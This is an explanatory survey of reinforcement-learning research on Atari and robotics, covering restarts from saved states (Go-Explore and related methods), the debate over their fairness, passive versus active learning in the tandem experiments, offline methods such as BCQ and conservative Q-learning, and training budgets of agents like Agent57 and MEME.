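Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, recorded one good game and started training episodes from states along it. The first episodes began near the end of the recording, where the agent had little left to learn. Whenever at least 20% of the agent's attempts from a starting point matched the demonstrator's score, they moved the starting point earlier, until the agent was playing from the normal start of the game.

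A cliff path that works like a combination lock, with N positions and two actions at each, shows how restarts can reduce the number of steps an agent needs. An agent that explores at random from the start needs about 2ᴺ steps to reach the reward. An agent that restarts near the reward and works backwards needs about N steps to learn each position, or N² in all. For 20 positions, that is about 400 steps instead of a million. Here too, though, an agent that kept track of what it had tried could avoid the exponential number of steps without restarts.

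The demonstration scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. Salimans and Chen recorded it with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes, which is also a form of restoring. The agent trained for about 50 billion frames, at least 250 times the usual number, and scored 74,500. It collected extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers hadn't known about. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so they could not repeat it to see how consistent the result was.

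The finished agent plays from the start without restoring saved states, and up to 30 idle steps at the beginning barely hurt its score. But when sticky actions repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to about 10,000. It had learned to play well close to one route through the game and was much worse at recovering when it strayed. The method also worked much less well on Gravitar and Pitfall.

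### How Go-Explore works

*Go-Explore* finds its own demonstrations. It addresses two problems, detachment and derailment, in agents that earn a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Detachment occurs when an agent leaves a promising area half explored and later can't find its way back because it has already used up the bonuses along the route. In derailment, the agent tries to return to a distant place, but its random exploratory actions throw it off course.

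The procedure has two phases. The first repeats four steps, and the second trains a network:

1. **Choose a saved state.** The program keeps an archive of cells, each a group of similar situations with one saved state. The simplest version shrinks each screen to an 11 by 8 greyscale image with eight levels of brightness, and screens that then look identical share a cell. The program favours cells that seem promising, such as those it has rarely visited.
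2. **Return to it.** The program restores the saved state. Compared with replaying all the actions that led there, this cut the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten.
3. **Explore.** It takes up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous one 95% of the time so that movement keeps a direction.
4. **Update the archive.** It adds any new cells. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old save.
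5. **Train a policy.** After the search, the program takes the best routes as demonstrations and trains a network backwards along them, with sticky actions switched on.

The first phase uses no neural network. It produces lists of joystick moves that work only if the game unfolds exactly the same way each time, so the second phase must train an agent that can handle randomness. In the 2019 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, training from a single route succeeded in only 40% of attempts, while training from ten routes succeeded in all five attempts.

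The search also found a bug. In 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level, the highest-scoring route kept the character in a treasure room where new gems appear indefinitely. The researchers removed these routes before training.

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) reported improved results, including for a variant that never restores a state. All agent scores below are averages measured with sticky actions.

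| Agent | Restores states in training | Hand-coded cells | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best | No | No | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, shrunken screens | Yes | No | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, game knowledge | Yes | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, return by policy | No | Yes | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Average human | – | – | 4,753 | 6,463 |

Pitfall is a jungle game with only 32 treasures in 255 rooms and many small penalties, so most agents learn to stand still or pace near the start.

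In the two versions that restore states, the final network is tested without restoring any. It plays from the ordinary start for at most 400,000 emulated frames, or just under two hours. The researchers selected the best network saved during each training run and tested it again on 1,000 new episodes. With shrunken screens, the routes for each game came from ten searches of 2 billion emulated frames each, and training usually took another 10 billion, for a total of 30 billion frames, or 150 times the usual budget.

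The hand-coded cells record the character's room and position and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys held. This information guided the search and accounts for most of the difference between the scores of 43,791 and 1.7 million. Without it, performance depends heavily on how well the cells divide up the game. In *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore*, Gallouédec and Dellandréa argue that Go-Explore can fail completely when the cells divide the game badly, and they replace the cells with a learned representation.

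The variant that returns by policy trains a network to travel to a chosen cell by following the sequence of cells that led there before. It faces sticky actions throughout training and needs no separate second phase. With hand-coded cells, it scored about a fifth as much as the version that restores states on Pitfall, and about an eighteenth as much on Montezuma's Revenge. Its scores were still rising when training stopped, so these ratios may overstate what restoring adds. Its scores on both games were still far above the previous best, so recording promising cells and returning to them helps even when the agent has to travel there itself.

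### Restarting where the agent is uncertain

Go-Explore separates searching from learning. Yin and colleagues instead added restarts to ordinary agents that learn as they play, in Atari games as well as Deep Sea. In the main Atari experiments, 30% of episodes began at the normal start. The rest began from the saved state with the highest uncertainty in a batch, with one random action before the agent took over.

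One measure of uncertainty shrinks each screen and counts how often the agent has seen similar ones. The other trains a network to predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network. Its predictions are usually poor on unfamiliar screens, so a large error suggests that the agent has rarely seen similar ones.

On Montezuma's Revenge, restarts raised an improved version of DQN to about 7,100 points. That beats the "average human" score of 4,753 that many papers use, but *Go-Explore* cites an average of 34,900 for human experts. On Private Eye, restarts made learning faster and more stable. They made little difference on Venture, where rewards are less rare. Even with restarts, the agent scored nothing on Pitfall.

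Yin and colleagues also tested variants of their method on Montezuma's Revenge. Restarting from a randomly chosen save worked significantly worse than restarting from the most uncertain of 8 or 64 saves. Never starting from the beginning also hurt performance, probably because the agent forgot how to play the opening. Restarts helped less when the agent already received a bonus for novelty, and that agent had to begin 70% of its episodes at the normal start to do well.

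While collecting data, the agent reached best scores of 14,300 on Montezuma's Revenge and 1,800 on Pitfall. The finished policy, which plays without restoring saved states, scored much lower. Restarts had led the agent to rewards that it did not learn to collect reliably.

*Adventurer* (2025) uses a similar scheme with PPO, a popular method that adjusts a policy directly. It stores the most novel states from each round of training and starts the next round's episodes from them. If the environment can't restore states, episodes begin from the normal start.

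### Restarts for robots

Much of the recent work on restarts concerns robots, which usually train in simulation because learning on a real robot is slow and can damage it. In a simulated task from Ecoffet and colleagues, a robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only if it succeeded. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found successful routes within 20 million frames, and 198 of its 200 training runs then produced a reliable policy.

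*Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) compares training with and without saved states for a simulated humanoid learning to open doors. The program saved the simulation whenever the robot entered a new stage of the task and used the saves as starting points. With the 100 most recent saves for each stage, the robot reached every stage within about 1,700 training iterations. With ten, it took more than 4,000. With none, training failed because early attempts to grasp the handle led to collision penalties, and the robot learned to avoid the handle.

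*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prepares the starting states in advance. Episodes of a robot assembly task begin with the arm reaching for the object, near it, holding it, or close to the goal. This method resembles the μ-resets of the previous section, with the simulator generating most of the distribution of starting states.

Returning an agent to its usual start is a weaker intervention, but it can also help. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), which covers tasks with no natural end, agents generally learned better policies with random resets, because the resets moved them out of poor situations they hadn't managed to escape. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) describes a trade-off in which going back to the start shortens the search for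 an agent that has wandered away from the goal but lengthens it for one that has moved closer.

### The dispute over restoring

The argument over whether this is a fair way to train began in November 2018, when Uber AI Labs announced Go-Explore in the post *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018). Part of the objection was about testing, because the announced results came from games whose only randomness was a variable wait at the start. The 2019 paper fixed this by adding sticky actions to the second phase and to the final tests, but the objection to restoring states during training remained.

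*Go-Explore* defends the use of saved states on the grounds that most applications of reinforcement learning will involve training in a simulator for the foreseeable future. If the goal is a robot that reliably finds survivors after a disaster, the paper argues, there is no reason in principle to care whether its training used saved states. The paper accepts that some agents have to learn in the real world, where earlier states cannot be restored, and proposes separate benchmarks for the two situations.

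Critics saw Atari as a stand-in for those real-world tasks. An agent that learns while running a water treatment plant can't reload after a bad decision, so a method that depends on reloading is little guide to training it. Critics also doubted that a solution found in a deterministic game would still work once chance was added, because it might depend on a sequence of moves too precise to repeat reliably. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say it was not a major problem in their experiments. They trained policies from shrunken-screen searches on 11 games. The final policy scored higher than the original routes on seven, the same on one and lower on three. The largest fall was on Gravitar, from 13,385 to 7,588.

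Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, argue that solving a simulator and using one are both legitimate aims, and that problems arise when a paper doesn't state which aim it has. A researcher who wants the best policy for a simulator should use every feature it offers and report the best policy found. They show the benefit of one such feature, restarts from random states, on a small task in which a car has to rock its way up a hill. PPO agents that trained with these restarts for the first 2 million steps, and without them after that, ended with a better policy than agents that never had them.

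A researcher who uses the simulator to study learning in the real world should give the agent a single copy, never restore a state, and count the reward it earns while learning. This standard is stricter than the one most of Go-Explore's critics applied. It also rules out training on many copies of a game at once, a common practice that draws little objection even though the real world can't be copied. Vandergrift and colleagues would therefore class even the version of Go-Explore that returns to states by policy as solving a simulator, since it learned Montezuma's Revenge on 256 copies of the game in parallel. Salimans and Chen trained their agent on the same game with 1,024 parallel workers, and Yin and colleagues also used several at once to collect data for theirs.

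## Learning from one's own experience and from another agent's

Restarting from saved states changes where an episode begins, but the agent still plays the episode itself. An agent can also learn from episodes that another agent played, as Guo and colleagues' network learned from a slow planner. In some games, the network did better when it played most of the training episodes itself. But its episodes contained different situations from the planner's, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of who played from that of the situations encountered.

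Later experiments trained two agents on the same data, which only one of them had generated. The agent that had not generated the data usually learned far less.

### Four ways to describe training data

Discussions of this subject often run together four descriptions of data. Data are on-policy or off-policy, depending on whether they come from the policy now being trained. A dataset is fixed if it has stopped growing. And data can come from someone else, such as another agent or a person. These descriptions can combine in many ways:

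| Situation | Who played | On-policy or off-policy | Do new data keep arriving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO in ordinary training | The learner | On-policy, or very nearly | Yes |
| DQN in ordinary training | The learner | Off-policy, mostly from recent versions of itself | Yes |
| DQN after someone freezes its replay buffer | The learner, earlier | Off-policy | No |
| Learning from a frozen copy of oneself that goes on playing | The copy | On-policy at first, then off-policy | Yes |
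| Learning alongside another agent as it trains | The other agent | Off-policy | Yes |
| Learning from another agent's recorded games | The other agent | Off-policy | No |

DQN learns off-policy, but all the data in its replay buffer come from its own play, so its success does not show that it can learn from another agent's data.

*On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling* (2026) points out that even on-policy data can misrepresent the policy that produced them, because a small sample may not match the policy's long-run behaviour. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and in nine visits to a state it has taken one action four times and the other five times. Deliberately taking the less frequent action on the tenth visit guarantees an even split, while sampling from the policy gives one only half the time.

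Offline reinforcement learning, called batch reinforcement learning in older papers, means learning a policy from a fixed dataset with no further interaction. It appeals to researchers in fields such as robotics and healthcare, where records already exist and new trials are expensive or dangerous.

### The corrective loop

An agent that acts on its own estimates tends to find out when they are too high. Suppose that on some Breakout screen, moving left is worth 3 and moving right is worth 1, but the agent's estimate for moving right is 5. The agent moves right and gets less than it estimated. If each new target is 1 and the step size is 0.1, the estimate falls to 4.6 after one try and to about 2.9 after seven, which is below the value of moving left, so the agent goes back to moving left.

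An agent that cannot act has no such protection. If its data contain no example of moving right on that screen, nothing lowers the estimate of 5. The error also spreads, because Q-learning uses the highest estimated value among the next actions in its targets. With γ at 0.99 and no immediate reward, the action that leads to this screen gets a target of 4.95 instead of the correct 2.97.

The loop corrects underestimates less well than overestimates. If moving right is worth 5 but the agent's estimate is 1, the agent keeps moving left and collects no evidence that the estimate is too low. Only exploration can correct this. With ε at 0.1 and four actions, the agent takes each unfavoured action about once in 40 decisions. It also learns nothing about situations its policy never reaches, such as play behind the wall in Breakout.

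Trying an action may not correct the agent's estimate of its value either. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this kind of correction "corrective feedback" and argue that Q-learning doesn't necessarily benefit from it. If the target overestimates the next state's value, trying the action again can reinforce the error. They link this problem to unstable learning and to poor results when rewards are noisy, rare or delayed, and they improved performance by weighting some transitions more heavily in training.

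### Extrapolation error

A network outputs a value for every action, including actions that never appear in its data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) uses the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that can result. The simplest cause is missing data. A dataset may also contain too few samples of a chance event to show how often each outcome occurs. Even with sufficient data, a network fits the situations most common in the dataset most closely, and these may be rare under the policy it is learning.

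They demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, a relative of DQN for tasks in which actions are continuous quantities such as the force at a joint. They trained agents that never acted on three kinds of data:

- A million steps from another agent's entire training run, with a lot of random noise in its actions to make the data varied.
- A million steps from an agent that had already finished training.
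- The replay buffer of an agent that was still training, with both agents learning from it as it filled up.

In all three cases, the agent that did not act performed much worse than the one that did. When this passive agent learned from the finished agent's data, it soon began choosing actions that this expert would not have taken, because it overrated them, and its value estimates grew without limit. The third case was the most surprising, because the gap between the agents was large in every trial even though both used the same algorithm and learned from the same data.

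### From kittens to Atari

The third case resembles a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, apart from three hours a day in a lit carousel. One kitten walked, and a mechanical linkage moved a second kitten in the same way, so both saw much the same things. After eight weeks, the researchers tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a safe surface with an apparent drop on one side. The kittens that had walked could tell the drop from the shallow side, while those that had been carried showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to move itself to learn to use its vision.

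Later researchers had trouble replicating the result. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues found that kittens that could not walk around still learned to judge depth if they had something interesting to watch, such as toy cars on a track. The kittens that were carried in the original experiment may simply have paid less attention.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of the experiment for Atari agents, where a lapse of attention can't be the explanation because both networks process every transition in every batch. They used Double-DQN, a variant of DQN that picks the best next action with the current network but takes that action's value from the older copy, which reduces overestimation. Their basic set-up, which they call tandem learning, works as follows:

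1. Two agents start with the same network design but different random weights.
2. The active agent plays the game and stores its transitions in a replay buffer.
3. The program draws batches from this buffer and trains both networks on the same batches in the same order.
4. The passive agent plays only in tests, and none of those games enter its training data.

Training lasted 200 rounds of a million "steps" each. These steps appear to be emulated frames, since Ostrovski and colleagues also report 200 million transitions for a dataset that its creators say contains 50 million transitions from 200 million frames. If so, they used the usual Atari budget of 200 million frames.

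In three runs of each of 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that had been enough for its partner to learn from. Ostrovski and colleagues call this the tandem effect. They also found it in simplified Atari games, in small control tasks such as balancing a pole, and with R2D2, a larger agent with a memory.

The two networks tended to agree on the value of the action the active agent preferred, but less on the values of the others. Halfway through training, they rated different actions highest in more than 75% of the states in the active agent's data, averaged over the 57 games. Two agents choosing at random among four actions would also disagree 75% of the time, although many Atari games have more actions. Disagreement doesn't always matter, because several actions often work equally well. In about 12 games, the passive network also greatly overestimated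 some values, and the overestimation grew during training.

### Testing the possible causes

Ostrovski and colleagues ran most of their further tests on four games. Breakout and Pong are fairly easy for these agents, while Seaquest and Space Invaders are harder.

The passive network's targets include its own estimates, a practice called bootstrapping, which could turn early mistakes into larger ones. To test whether this explained the passive network's poor performance, one experiment trained both networks on the same targets, computed entirely by the active agent's networks, for the same actions in the same order. The passive network no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games, such as Pong. Bootstrapping therefore makes the errors larger but does not seem to be their main source.

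Extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, so its weaker performance was not due to too little training. Switching to Adam, a newer method for adjusting the network's weights, improved both agents but left the gap between them about the same.

The choice of actions in the data mattered more. When the active agent acted randomly more often, the passive agent's score rose relative to the active agent's. Part of this rise reflects the active agent's lower scores in games that need precise control, which is why the researchers compared relative scores. Sticky actions also add randomness, but they had no substantial effect. They repeat the agent's previous action, so they do little to show what the neglected actions would do.

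The researchers also gave the passive agent a larger replay buffer, while the active agent kept learning from its latest million transitions. The larger buffer helped somewhat, but it mostly delayed the passive agent's decline.

#### Starting from identical weights

The original pair began with different random weights, so a small initial difference might have grown during training. To rule this out, the researchers trained one agent normally for part of the run and then made an exact copy of it. The source agent stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on those games. The two had identical policies at first, so the copy began with on-policy data from an agent that already played well.

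The copy's performance still collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. When the researchers froze the replay buffer instead and trained the copy on its contents, the collapse was slower. The frozen buffer holds only a million transitions, but they come from many successive versions of the agent, whereas a single frozen policy rarely takes an action it doesn't favour, however many transitions it produces.

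In another version, the original agent repeatedly trained for one more round and then returned to its weights at the split. This produced unlimited data from many slightly different policies. The copy did better than with a frozen policy, but not clearly better than with a frozen buffer.

#### Regression without bootstrapping

Next, Ostrovski and colleagues replaced Q-learning in the copy's training with an ordinary supervised problem, predicting the actual return that followed each recorded action. The targets included no estimates and no maximum over actions.

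The copy's predictions became accurate on the recorded actions, but its play collapsed just as badly. A copy that started from random weights also learned to predict the returns but never played better than chance.

A network can predict values accurately on recorded data and still lead to bad play, because the data may contain few examples of some actions the agent must choose between. Suppose there are four possible actions, and 97% of the data for some screen show a move left. The network can have a low average error by valuing that action correctly, even if it is wildly wrong about the other three. But the agent compares all four values when it chooses an action, so a single overestimate can change its choice. The bad action then leads to less familiar screens, where further mistakes are more likely.

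#### Tied layers and complete answers

In another test of these five-layer networks, the passive network used the active network's weights in its lower layers and trained only the remaining layers on the shared data. The more layers it shared, the better it performed, and it did as well as the active agent when it trained only the final layer. Ostrovski and colleagues take this as a hint that the problem lies in how a network generalises to rare actions, though they did not measure that directly.

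The evidence on network size is less clear. According to the paper's main text, the gap was smaller for wider networks and larger for deeper ones, but the appendix describes the opposite pattern and presents it as agreement.

A further test trained the passive network to match the active network's value for every action on each screen, instead of learning only about the action in the data. This greatly narrowed the gap and closed it in some games, but not all. The main difference from the shared-target test was that the passive network was now given values for the actions the active agent had not taken. So the recorded screens were mostly good enough, and much of what the passive agent lacked was information about the other actions available on them.

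### Adding some of the learner's own data

If the passive agent fails because nothing corrects its own mistakes, training on some of its own games should help. Ostrovski and colleagues let both agents play, stored each agent's transitions in a separate buffer, and trained the passive agent on a mixture of the two buffers. The performance gap between the agents shrank substantially when 10 to 20% of the transitions were the passive agent's own, and disappeared when half were.

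These percentages describe the training batches, not the amount of play. The passive agent had to play to fill its buffer, so the result doesn't show that an agent can manage with a tenth of the usual interaction.

Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, tested something closer to that. A passive agent played 10% of the episodes, an active agent played the rest, and both trained on the same batches from a shared buffer. Over 55 Atari games, the passive agent still did clearly worse than the active agent. This may differ from the earlier result because of the amount and variety of the passive agent's own play, since it contributed only one episode in ten instead of filling its own buffer.

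Lin and colleagues studied a popular exploration method in which a group of agents take turns playing and share all their data. With ten agents, each produces about a tenth of the data it learns from. In most games, the individual members did worse than a single Double-DQN agent trained on the same total amount of data. The group could often make up for this at test time by voting on each action, which helps explain why earlier researchers, who often reported only the group's score, missed the problem. Larger buffers did not reliably help in the four Atari games they tested. However, the members outperformed the passive agent in the 10% experiment, so the wider range of situations in the group's data probably helped.

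*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tandem experiment with DreamerV3, an agent that trains its policy inside a simulator it has learned from data. The experiment covered 31 tasks, mostly simulated robots, with three runs of a million steps on each. One agent learned from the active agent's batches in their original order, and another had access to the active agent's complete history from the start of training. Both generally did worse than the active agent. The one with the complete history sometimes learned faster at first because it could use successful episodes immediately, and in a simplified Space Invaders it may have solved the task without any play of its own.

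In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The passive agents failed because they wandered into areas that their training data barely covered. In the paper's example, the median location on the active agent's path appeared 650 times in its training data, compared with 54.5 times for the path of the passive agent with the complete history and 37 times for the path of the one that followed the original order.

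Chen and colleagues then let the agent with the complete history play 2,000 steps after every 20,000 steps of its training schedule, so that 10% of its data was its own. This raised its performance to the active agent's level in the tasks they highlight. A second version played only when its learned simulator made much larger errors on its latest test episodes than on stored data. It achieved similar results with an average of 5.67% own data, not counting the test episodes, which also take place in the real task.

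Passive agents improved when they trained on their own data, and also when the agent producing the data explored more widely. They performed worse when they trained on only the second half of the active agent's history, by which point it was already playing well. Successful episodes contain few examples of what happens after a mistake.

### Does an agent need to interact?

From their experiments, Ostrovski and colleagues argue that interaction is more than a way to gather data, because it also keeps learning stable. Their case can be set out in six steps:

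1. The active agent learns to play well, so its batches are good enough for at least one learner with this network and algorithm.
2. The passive agent has the same network design, algorithm and batches, but usually fails. So whether the data are good enough depends on the learner as well as on the data.
3. The failure persists with the active agent's targets, with more updates, with another optimiser, from identical starting weights and without bootstrapping. None of these can be the whole explanation.
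4. The failure is less severe when the data include more of the neglected actions, when the passive network learns values for all actions, or when it trains fewer layers. The likely cause is therefore incorrect values for actions that the data rarely include.
5. When an agent acts, it tries the actions it overrates and collects data about them. Mixing in such data removes the gap.
6. So an agent needs to interact in order to learn reliably.

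Steps 1 to 3 follow closely from the experiments. Step 4 is an inference from several indirect tests, but their results agree, and Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with a very different agent.

The argument's weak point is the move from step 5 to step 6. Interaction solves the problem, but other solutions may exist, and step 4 already mentions other changes that help. A dataset with enough examples of the neglected actions might work, as might an algorithm that avoids actions with little data. Ostrovski and colleagues allow for this by calling interaction necessary only "for the most part".

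### Atari agents that learned offline

The best-known evidence that interaction is not strictly necessary predates the tandem experiments. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) trained DQN agents on 60 Atari games with sticky actions, five runs per game, and saved all of the agents' experience. Each run produced 50 million transitions from 200 million frames. They then trained new agents on this data alone, with five times as many updates as the original agents had.

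In the table below, 0% is random play and 100% is the fully trained online DQN, so the scores are not human-normalised. QR-DQN learns the range of returns an action might lead to instead of only the average. REM, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced, learns many value estimates and trains on a different random mixture of them at each training step.

| Offline agent | Median score | Games in which it beat the online DQN (of 60) |
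|---|---|---|
| DQN with its original optimiser | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN with Adam | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 |

These agents learned strong policies from another agent's data without playing any games during training. In most games, the last three outperformed the agent that produced the data. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that an agent must act to learn to act well.

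The results are less favourable to offline learning than they appear in the last three rows. Only the first row compares the same algorithm online and offline, and there the offline agent does worse despite five times as many updates. The other rows compare an improved offline algorithm with the original online DQN. Ostrovski and colleagues found that the Adam optimiser also improves online agents, so part of the offline agent's advantage in the second row probably comes from the optimiser.

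The offline agents also had indirect help from the game. Their performance began to fall after a certain number of updates, and Agarwal and colleagues periodically tested them in the game and reported the best results. Someone without access to the game would have needed another way to decide when to stop training.

#### Why the results differ

Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Agarwal and colleagues' because of the size of the dataset. Over a full run, their passive agent received data from the same length of play, but its buffer held only a million transitions at a time. By the time its partner played well, the early mistakes were no longer in the buffer. Agarwal and colleagues' agents could learn throughout training from both the good play and the many mistakes that another agent had made and later corrected.

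When trained on a random 10% of the records, QR-DQN and REM still performed about as well as the online DQN on most of the five games tested. With 1%, their performance fell drastically. They also did well when trained on only the first 20 million frames, which came from an agent that was still playing badly. In most games, they beat the best policy that generated those frames.

The choice of algorithm also affects how well a passive agent learns. When Ostrovski and colleagues paired a passive QR-DQN agent with an active Double-DQN agent, the passive agent matched the active one in Space Invaders and outperformed it in Breakout. But in Pong and Seaquest, it performed worse or less stably than an ordinary passive agent.

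Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used much narrower data. They trained a DQN agent for 10 million steps, stopped its training, and had it play another 10 million. It acted at random 20% of the time in four episodes out of five, and almost never in the rest. Many algorithms trained on these 10 million transitions, including the standard ones, did worse than both the partly trained agent and a DQN trained online with the same amount of data. A large dataset is evidently not enough if a single policy produced all of it.

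#### Staying close to the data

One remedy is to stop the learner from choosing actions for which it has little evidence. The 2018 paper by Fujimoto and colleagues introduced one such method, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), and the 2019 benchmark adapted it to Atari. A second network estimates how likely each action is in the data, and the learner considers only actions whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely action's.

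Suppose that on a Breakout screen, the data show moving left 80% of the time, staying still 16%, pressing the button 3% and moving right 1%. If the fraction is 0.1, an action needs a probability of more than 8%, a tenth of the probability of moving left, so only moving left and staying still remain. An overestimate for moving right then cannot affect the agent's choice or its targets. The method becomes ordinary Q-learning if the fraction is 0, and imitates the most common action if it is 1.

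In the benchmark, BCQ outperformed all the other methods and matched or exceeded the partly trained agent playing without its random actions. Fujimoto and colleagues compare BCQ to a robust form of imitation. The 2018 paper proves that the basic method does at least as well as the policy that produced the data, starting from any state in the dataset, for tasks with a finite number of states and no randomness. However, the learner may exclude a good action because it is rare.

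Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar, Aurick Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, allows every action but adds a penalty to the training objective. In its usual form, the penalty for each recorded state and action is proportional to:

log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)

The sum runs over all the available actions. Suppose there are only two, the action in the data is moving left, and the network gives it a value of 3. The expression is about 2.13 if the network gives moving right a value of 5, but only about 0.13 if it gives moving right a value of 1. Training reduces this expression, so it lowers the value of an action that the data don't support, unless the rewards give a strong enough reason to keep it high. When trained on only 1% of Agarwal and colleagues' records, the method did much better than QR-DQN and REM on several of the five Atari games tested.

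#### One network for many games

Researchers have since trained much larger models on the same Atari records. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes* (2022) used a conservative form of Q-learning to train a single network on 40 games. Performance improved with network size and reached near-human level with up to 80 million parameters. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) instead trained a sequence model to predict the next action from recent screens and the return that followed, which avoided estimating the value of untried actions. The model then played by predicting the actions that go with a high return. A single model could play up to 46 games at close to human level.

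Both show that a particular learner can do without interaction, but because their data came from agents that had learned by playing, they don't show that good data can be produced without any interaction. *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions* (2023) describes a method that needs even less from the original player. It learns useful features from raw YouTube videos, with no recorded actions or rewards, and then uses them for offline Atari. This fits the tied-layers result, in which a passive agent did well once most of its network came from elsewhere.

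### The conjecture about fixed data

Ostrovski and colleagues end with a broader conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is "unstable on (almost) any fixed data distribution". A fixed distribution can be a fixed dataset or an endless supply of new games from a policy that never changes. They expect training on such data to go wrong eventually unless the algorithm has strong constraints or other built-in assumptions that prevent it.

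The evidence supports them for ordinary Q-learning on narrow data. Their copied agents collapsed when trained on data from the policy they started with, and the standard methods in the 2019 Atari benchmark also did badly with data from a single policy. In Chen and colleagues' robot tasks, agents that work very differently also had difficulty learning passively.

The offline successes show that an agent can learn to play well from another agent's data, though many readers might conclude the opposite from the tandem experiments. The conjecture is weaker than that conclusion, and the successes don't clearly contradict it. BCQ and conservative Q-learning have the kind of constraint it exempts. QR-DQN and REM are harder to classify because they have no explicit rule keeping them close to the data. They performed well for five times the usual number of updates, but Agarwal and colleagues also saw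 offline agents get worse with further training, as the conjecture predicts.

The exemptions make the conjecture hard to refute, because if a method remains stable, a defender can always say that something in its design acts as a constraint. A useful test would be to define in advance what counts as a constraint, then train QR-DQN and REM on the full 50 million transitions for far longer, without using test games to decide when to stop.

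## How many episodes agents play, and how fast

An agent that has to keep acting in order to learn needs a steady supply of new steps, and the price of a step varies enormously. A real Atari console gives an agent 15 decisions a second. The fastest simulators of 2026 run thousands of copies of a game side by side and produce a million or more. A training run takes roughly this long:

(number of steps × time per step) + (number of network updates × time per update)

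If steps take almost no time or compute, an agent can collect fresh data for every few updates and then discard it, but if steps are slow or need a lot of compute, it makes sense to train on each one hundreds of times. Agents built for these two situations use different algorithms and run into different problems.

### From 200 million frames to 90 billion

Some of DQN's successors trained on far more than its 200 million frames (38.6 days of play) per game. Ape-X (2018), R2D2 (2019) and Agent57 (2020) ran many copies of a game at once, each played by its own process, called an actor. The actors sent their transitions to a shared replay buffer, and a separate process trained the network on them. This let the agents play tens of billions of frames of each game.

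Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. DeepMind (2020), which built it, reported that deep reinforcement-learning agents had until then consistently failed on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing. (Go-Explore, which restores saved states, had already done well on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall.)

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) then introduced MEME, which passed the human reference on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or 75 days of play. Agent57 had needed 78 billion frames, or 41 years. The factor of 200 compares the frames each agent needed on its slowest game. Averaged over the games, the reduction was 63-fold.

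| Agent | Frames per game | Time at 60 frames a second | Games above the human reference (of 57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 200 million | 39 days | 49 |
| Muesli | 200 million | 39 days | 52 |
| MEME | 200 million | 39 days | 54 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 193 days | 57 |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 10.6 years | 51 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 47.5 years | 57 |

MuZero succeeded at only two more games when it played a hundred times as much, although the two results may come from different versions of the agent. Most of the games it still failed probably had rare rewards. In such games, an agent that hasn't found the reward learns little from playing the same way for longer.

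More recent work has gone back to training agents on 200 million frames, aiming for higher scores from the same amount of experience. These papers usually report the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of the human-normalised scores from all games and runs, which keeps one enormous score from dominating the result. *Beyond the Rainbow* (Clark et al., 2025) added six published improvements to Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, and reached an IQM of 7.6 on 60 games. A high-end desktop PC can train this agent on 200 million frames within 12 hours, compared with Roderick and colleagues' ten and a half days for the original DQN code.

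The highest score at this budget may belong to Disco57, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe as a learning rule that was itself learned. A second neural network, rather than a hand-written formula like the Q-learning update, determines how each agent changes. The researchers trained this second network on the experience of a large population of agents, adjusting it to make the agents play better. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the research, gives an IQM of 13.86, and the leaderboard Codesota's *Atari 2600* lists that score at 200 million frames. This budget excludes the play used to find the rule, which took place on the same 57 games. However, Oh and colleagues report that the rule also performed well on other sets of games that it had not been trained on.

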